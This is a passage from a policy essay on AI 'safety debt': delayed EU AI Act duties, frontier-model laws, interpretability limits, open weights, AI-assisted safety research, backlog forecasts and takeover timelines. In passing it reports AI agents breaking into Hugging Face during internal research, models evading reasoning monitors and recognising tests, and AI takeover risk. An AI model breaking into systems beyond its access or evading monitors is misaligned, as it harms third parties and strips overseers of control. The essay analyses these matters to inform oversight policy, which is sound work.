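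Many exemptions may not last long, since companies update AI software often. But an exemption gives a company a reason to call an update minor or put off a useful improvement, as some owners of old American power plants did. The 2030 deadline for public authorities avoids this problem because it applies whether or not anyone changes their systems.

For existing systems, only the deadline for marking AI-generated content has passed so far. It fell on 2 December 2026, too recently for anyone to know how many companies met it.

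### The case for waiting, and the case against

According to the Omnibus, the rules were delayed because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for certifying systems. Without a standard, a company has to guess how much testing will be enough, and may have to redo the work when the standard appears. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the extra time should let the EU's standards committee finish. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) welcomes the greater certainty about dates but warns businesses that the delay does not materially reduce the work they must do.

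New York's experience gives this argument some support. Local Law 144 took effect with a vague definition and weak data requirements, and many of the resulting audits are little help in judging whether a tool is biased. A company that rushes out a poor assessment spends money without protecting anyone, and may be reluctant to pay for a better one later.

Cost mattered more in Colorado. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry expected the 2024 law to drive companies out of the state. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the law's replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The case is a warning about postponement in general, because the delay to June gave the law's opponents more time to have it replaced.

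Waiting mainly harms people such as job applicants whom a biased tool rejects in the meantime. The missing standards and authorities were unfinished public work, so the EU responded to one delay by permitting another. Its new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. The Omnibus says the European Commission should have the supporting measures in place "in due time", but if they are late again, companies can make the same argument for another postponement.

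Late standards are a good reason to start the duties later, but a much weaker reason to exempt everything launched during the delay. The EU could have kept August 2026 as the cut-off and required any system launched after that to comply by December 2027. Some companies would have had to alter products they designed before the standards existed, which can be expensive. But the EU expects this of makers who supply public authorities, and gives them until 2030. A similar deadline for systems supplied to private users would have allowed plenty of time without exempting the older systems indefinitely.

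The Omnibus also increased oversight in some ways, by giving the Commission's AI Office stronger powers and adding the ban on using AI to make non-consensual sexual images. But it softened a duty to train staff about AI and moved industrial machinery out of the main high-risk rules, although the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the law on machinery.

### General-purpose models already released

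The EU treats older general-purpose models more strictly than older high-risk systems. Developers of models released before August 2025 have two extra years, but they must comply by 2 August 2027 even if they don't change the models. Frontier developers replace their models so often that they will probably have withdrawn many of the older ones by then without ever making them comply. This is mostly harmless when a model runs only on the developer's computers, because nobody can use it after it is withdrawn. But if the developer has published the weights, people who downloaded them can keep running the model.

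California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, only partly covers older models. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, including those involving older models. But developers must publish a detailed report only when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A model released before the law took effect does not need such a report if the developer leaves it largely unchanged. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is based on California's law and appears to make a similar distinction.

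California's law turns the companies' voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties, but it lets each company write its own. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer can therefore still weaken a commitment before having to act on it, if it explains why.

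## Can missed safety work on frontier AI be made up later?

A law can require a missing safety check, but someone must be able to carry it out. Wallich and Douglas, who applied the idea of safety debt to AI, give four reasons why this debt is harder to repay than the technical debt in ordinary software. AI capabilities keep changing, some of the missing work depends on unsolved scientific problems, the harm can fall on outsiders, and attackers look for the gaps. Banks, platforms and cloud providers faced most of these difficulties too, so their record is a partial guide to what to expect with AI.

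### Old difficulties and new ones

Missed safety work has harmed people outside a company before. The Rohingya could not make Facebook catch up on its missing moderation, but a regulator can sometimes give a company a reason to do the work, as the FCA did at Monzo.

Attackers exploited gaps in earlier industries too. Hackers read government emails with the help of a key that Microsoft should have retired. Nobody was looking for gaps to exploit in the checks on old drugs and pesticides, and this difference affects how much partial work is worth. Finishing 95 per cent of the checks removes about 95 per cent of the exposure if harm occurs at random among unchecked cases, but it may leave most of the exposure in place if someone is searching for a way in. AI agents can also exploit a gap without any outside attacker, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face.

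A bigger difference is that AI capabilities keep changing. Coinbase's backlog grew quickly, but checking a customer in 2022 was much the same job as in 2018. A drug approved in 1950 was still the same drug in 1984, so even late evidence about it was useful. A test of an AI model covers only that model, and within months the developer may replace the model with one whose abilities were never tested.

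Methods of checking can also stop working. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that models write out before answering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A developer that had fully met an obligation to monitor written reasoning could therefore fall behind again without skipping any work. Microsoft's security targets also changed, but no method of checking in the earlier cases lost its effectiveness in quite this way.

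Unsolved science is the problem with the fewest precedents. The Dronology team did not know how to hand control to a human pilot safely, and the EPA had to guess at the toxicity of many chemicals. In the other cases, people knew how to do the missing work. Facebook in Myanmar faced hostile users, risks to outsiders and a constant stream of new material, but it could still have hired more people who read Burmese.

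### A debt with no known method of repayment

Researchers in *interpretability* study what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models. Their work matters for safety because a developer that claims its model will behave well needs evidence beyond good behaviour in tests, especially now that models can often recognise a test.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand fully how neural networks work by breaking them down into parts people can understand. On 3 December 2026 the team said its priorities had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and the team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors built on these tools, but Lindsey does not consider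 them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had similarly turned away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

No law or promise required Anthropic to understand its models completely before releasing them, so the unfinished research is not itself an oversight duty that was put off. But some safety claims may require nearly complete understanding. If a developer claims that its model has no hidden aims, and nobody can read those aims reliably, the claim lacks evidence that no amount of money can guarantee by a given date. Monzo could shorten its repairs by hiring more reviewers. More researchers would probably help with interpretability too, but nobody can say how many it would take or how long they would need.

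The change of priorities makes sense if dangerous systems may arrive soon, since a partial tool next year could be more useful than a complete theory that comes too late. It also gives the hardest part of the problem a smaller share of the effort, like an agency doing its easier cases first.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is less cautious about full understanding. It argues that researchers misread the early evidence that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In one well-known image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer seemed to make sense. Cammarata reports that with ordinary design improvements, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them are easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds for the largest language models, researchers could make up the missed work of understanding them one neuron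 or circuit at a time, which no known method now allows. They would still have to show that understanding the parts is enough to predict what the whole model will do.

### Weights that nobody can recall

AI developers have an easier job than banks in one respect. Monzo had to review 217,000 customers, but a developer that keeps its model on its own computers can add a missing filter for all users at once, or switch the model off.

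A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot fix or recall the copies people download. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) describes open weights as trained weights released for anyone to download and run. Each copy works without any connection to the developer, so deleting the original, changing the licence or publishing a safer version leaves existing copies as they were. The download does not include filters that run on the developer's servers, and anyone with a copy can train it further, which can weaken its safety training.

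The closest earlier case to a published model is the gene therapy Elevidys, which doctors cannot reverse once a child has received it. But doctors know who those patients are, whereas nobody has a list of everyone who holds a copy of a published model.

The same independence makes open models useful. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Outside researchers can also examine an open model's internal activity directly, which they usually can't do with a closed one. It hardly matters that a small farming model can't be recalled, but if a frontier model is published before a safety check is finished, the check can no longer protect anyone from the copies already made.

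Open models also limit what a cautious developer of closed models can achieve. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each major open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached its benchmark score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the closed model it matched, Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December, with no stronger open model available, the gap had widened to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI.

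If dangerous abilities spread to open models as quickly as benchmark scores do, a filter on the first closed model controls access to a new ability for only about two to six months, until people can get it from an open model. Delaying a release by six weeks to finish a filter therefore adds at most six weeks of protection, and less if a rival releases a similar model during that time.

These figures may understate or overstate the real gaps. Laboratories may have private models that reached the same scores earlier, as Raschka points out, so an ability may take longer to spread from the first company to everyone else than the figures suggest. Open developers may also learn from the leaders' products, and if so, a pause at the front would delay them too. But a high score on general benchmarks does not show whether a model has a particular dangerous ability, and some dangerous abilities could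 spread faster than average.

### Letting AI do the overdue research

Optimists argue that AI may be able to do the overdue safety work itself, an option that banks and drug regulators did not have in the earlier cases.

In July 2023, OpenAI's superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human, and then use large amounts of computing power to do far more research than people could. The team would have to find a way to train such a system on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, check the result, and test the process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods detected them. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems. It disbanded the team after ten months, but the plan looks more feasible now than it did then, because models have become much better at research.

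The best evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which set eight open-ended problems in AI research, including one on making models resist hostile prompts. The AI under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same AI coder. The best human attempt at each problem was the standard for judging the AI.

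Claude Opus 5.5 matched that standard with less than half the computing time, making it 2.3 times as efficient, though the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for another year, the leading model would be about 37 times as efficient as the best expert. A developer with a long list of overdue studies could then get through them faster than any earlier industry could have.

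AI also speeds up human researchers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a training program run faster, each using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. People with the newer model got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with the older one did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

Anthropic has already used AI to meet one safety goal early. In February 2026 it gave itself until January 2027 to develop a method that could match the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, nearly three months ahead of schedule, with an automated system. Anthropic itself judged whether the goal was met. The system also finds weaknesses without necessarily fixing them, so it may at first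 add to the work left to do.

### Where the optimistic case is weak

AI does best at research when it can easily measure success, which it often can't do in safety research. An attack on a filter either works or fails, but a study of whether a future model might deceive people is much harder to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of their problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half or more. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison with human experts is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the scores.

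The quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling about every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' chosen solutions and found that none contained a major component new to the research literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either, so the problems or the time limit may be the reason. But closing a gap that exists because nobody has found a method may require that kind of invention.

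AI models are also weak at choosing what to study. In *TASTE*, a separate test with a similar name, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) also report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions.

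The same skills also speed up work on making AI more capable. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that progress on small problems carries over to frontier research. Still, anyone who cites the three-month doubling as evidence that AI will finish the safety work should also expect the systems that need that work to arrive sooner.

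If AIs help with the missed safety work, someone has to check what they produce. Coinbase's contractors cleared alerts quickly but often badly, and AIs doing safety research could repeat this on a larger scale. If an AI wrongly concludes that a monitoring method works, the developer may rely on that method for every later model, whereas a faulty review of one alert affects one customer. The danger is greatest when the AI is helping to determine whether it can be trusted, because the developer would be relying on it to report honestly about itself.

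TasteVal gives a small example of such checking. Two AI monitors watched the exchanges between researcher and coder, and another AI looked for cheating in the finished work. It flagged none of the official solutions from four leading models, but people re-examined only flagged solutions. Jaffe and Sherburn had also designed the problems to make cheating difficult. People can check some safety work without trusting the AI that produced it, by trying out an attack or running a mathematical proof through a proof checker. For other work, the time AI saves depends on how much people have to repeat.

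Finally, faster research cannot undo any harm from the months that a model has already spent in use without proper monitoring.

### A forecast for an invented developer

Overdue work in the earlier cases often took between three and five years. Coinbase Europe spent almost three years reviewing old transactions after it corrected its software. Microsoft automated the replacement of its consumer keys three and a half years after it should have retired the stolen one, and Monzo worked under its restriction for four and a half years. We know about these cases because the companies were caught, so they may be slower than most.

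AI models change much faster. Raschka dates Claude Fable 5 to 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 to 1 September, and Anthropic's *Announcements* gives 9 November for Fable 5.2, so the releases were 84 and 69 days apart. At that pace, a developer would release about 14 models during a three-year repair and 24 during a five-year one. OpenAI extended its monitoring about four months after the Hugging Face breach, which was fast by any earlier standard but longer than either gap between releases.

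The backlog formula can show how this might play out. Suppose a developer has 60 overdue safety checks, including 12 for which it has no method. It releases a model every ten weeks, and each release adds 20 checks, four of which have no known method. Its staff properly complete 16 checks in ten weeks. These numbers are invented, and chosen so that the staff can just keep up with the new checks they know how to do.

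| Assumption | Backlog after 30 weeks | Backlog after 150 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Steady releases | 72 | 120 |
| A 30-week pause, then steady releases | 12 | 60 |
| AI doubles the rate of checking, and releases stay steady | 24 | 72 |
| AI doubles the rate of checking and also halves the time between releases | 84 | 180 |
| AI doubles the rate of checking and finds methods for six unsolved checks per release | 24 | 0 |

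If releases are steady, the backlog doubles in just under three years, and all of the growth comes from checks that nobody knows how to do. This forecast overestimates the backlog if one test can cover several models, or if the developer withdraws old models, so their checks no longer matter. It underestimates the backlog if some completed checks are faulty, or if more capable models need more checks.

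In a 30-week pause, the staff can finish all the checks they know how to do. A longer pause helps only if researchers find new methods in the meantime. Once releases resume, the backlog slowly returns to 60. A six-week pause, the minimum that Anthropic has announced for its next pretraining run, would clear about ten checks, and 24 weeks after releases resumed, the backlog would be back to its original size. The forecast fails if the staff spend the pause preparing the next model, or if that model is so much more capable that it needs several releases' worth of checks at once. The forecast would be too pessimistic if the pause gave researchers time to solve the harder problems.

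Whether AI help clears the backlog depends on what the AI can do. If it only speeds up known checks, the backlog falls to 24 checks and then climbs to 72. If it also speeds up releases, the developer ends up with more overdue checks than it would have had without AI. If it can find new methods, the whole backlog is gone within 60 weeks. These forecasts all assume that the AI's work is sound. It closes 32 checks every ten weeks, while 16 new checks of the known kind arrive. If more than half of its work is faulty, as it was for Coinbase's contractors, even the backlog of known checks will grow.

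After 30 weeks, both developers have 24 overdue checks. The developer whose AI has found new methods lacks a method for only six of them, while the developer whose AI has found none has no known way to do any. A manager could not tell from the total alone which company was heading for 72 overdue checks and which for zero.

On present evidence, frontier developers will probably complete many of the safety checks they know how to do, often within months if they halt some of their own work until the checks are done. The list of checks that no one yet has a method for will probably keep growing as long as new models arrive every few months. An independent count showing that this list had shrunk over a full year of normal releases would be good evidence against that forecast. Once a model's weights are published, later work cannot add missing protections to the copies people already hold.

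### How much time there is

Taking three years to make up missed safety work may be acceptable if serious danger is 20 years away. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026, thinks it could be much closer. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano, in a lecture in Toronto that November, called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them.

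Christiano, an OpenAI board member, puts the risk of AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent and wants laboratories to stop their work on better algorithms now (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He puts the risk over three years at nearly 50 per cent if laboratories take no active steps to prevent a takeover (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). He also expects AI itself to speed up progress (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). When he joined the board, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

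If he is right, the speed of a repair matters a great deal. With the 10 per cent risk spread evenly over the year, the chance of a takeover before the repair was finished would be about 3 per cent for a four-month repair like OpenAI's and nearly 50 per cent for a three-year one. These are one expert's judgements, and there have been no past takeovers from which to calculate a rate.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also consider advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but they expect slow change in people and organisations to limit how fast it transforms society. Their paper develops the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. If a hospital takes five years to adapt its work to a new AI system, its regulator has some of that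 time to do the checks.

Much of the disagreement is about whether many organisations must adopt a system before it can cause serious harm. If they must, slow adoption gives regulators and developers time. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal research at OpenAI, before any customer had adopted the model. Some organisations also adopt technology quickly but check it slowly, as Coinbase did when its monthly sign-ups grew fifteenfold in 16 months. Slow institutions are therefore only partly reassuring, because the habits that delay the use of AI also delay the work of making it safe.

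Kapoor and colleagues treat the question as open. They are founding a research organisation to gather evidence on, among other things, the prospects for self-improving AI. Christiano's timetable would look more likely if AI began to shorten the time between major advances even when computing power stayed the same. If AI kept doing better on research benchmarks while the pace of real advances barely changed, the evidence would favour Kapoor and colleagues' timetable.

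### A register of unfinished work

Wallich and Douglas's proposed register of debt cards would at least show what safety work a developer has put off. Anthropic's published safety goals partly do this. Each goal has a target date, and when Anthropic completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the old wording to a public archive. Readers can then compare the original goal with what Anthropic says it achieved, which is difficult with Microsoft's security programme. But Anthropic chooses its own goals, so it can leave out gaps it would rather not mention.

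A more useful register would start from the developer's safety claims and keep checks with a known method apart from those without one. Two entries for the invented developer might look like this:

| | Check with a known method | Check without a known method |
|---|---|---|
| Safety claim | Staff can stop any agent within an hour | The model behaves the same way in real use as in tests |
| Missing evidence | An outside test of the alarms and shutdown procedure | A reliable way to detect hidden aims |
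| Systems affected | Two models in use | Every model, including one with published weights |
| Due date | 1 March | None until researchers find a method |
| Limit in the meantime | No new release after 1 March if the test is unfinished | No unsupervised control of critical systems, and no more published weights |
| Who can close the entry | An assessor whom the developer neither chooses nor pays | The same assessor |

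Keeping a register takes little work compared with the checks themselves, but it would not get them done, just as the EPA's count of old chemicals did not get those chemicals reviewed. A register can also make the developer that records the most gaps look the worst, which would give developers a reason to leave entries out, much as some New York employers kept their bias audits private. Legal protection for gaps that a developer reports promptly might help, along with penalties for those it hides. Some entries would also have to stay confidential, since a public list of unguarded weaknesses would help attackers. A regulator could hold the full version and publish only the number of entries, their age and how many lack a known method.

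The release condition makes the register binding, because a developer must complete the overdue check before its next launch. OpenAI's partial halt after the Hugging Face breach is the most encouraging example, though it is only one case. The condition would work best if it also covered rivals, so that no developer fell behind by obeying it.

Requiring a safety check before release works much better when developers already know how to do the check. If a developer had to solve interpretability before its next launch, the rule would be a ban of unknown length, and pressure to waive it would grow every month. FedRAMP gave way under that kind of pressure when it approved GCC High without the diagrams it had demanded. When no method exists yet, it is more realistic to limit what the system may do until someone finds one, much as the Dronology team kept its drones on separate routes. If Christiano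 is right about the danger, even strict limits on use may not be enough for the most capable models, and such a ban may be safer.

None of these conditions can affect weights that a developer has already published. Kapoor and colleagues call for making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, repairing vulnerable software protects people whichever model an attacker uses. A regulator could also require developers to finish every check for which a method is known before they publish a model's weights, since there will be no later release of the same weights to hold back.
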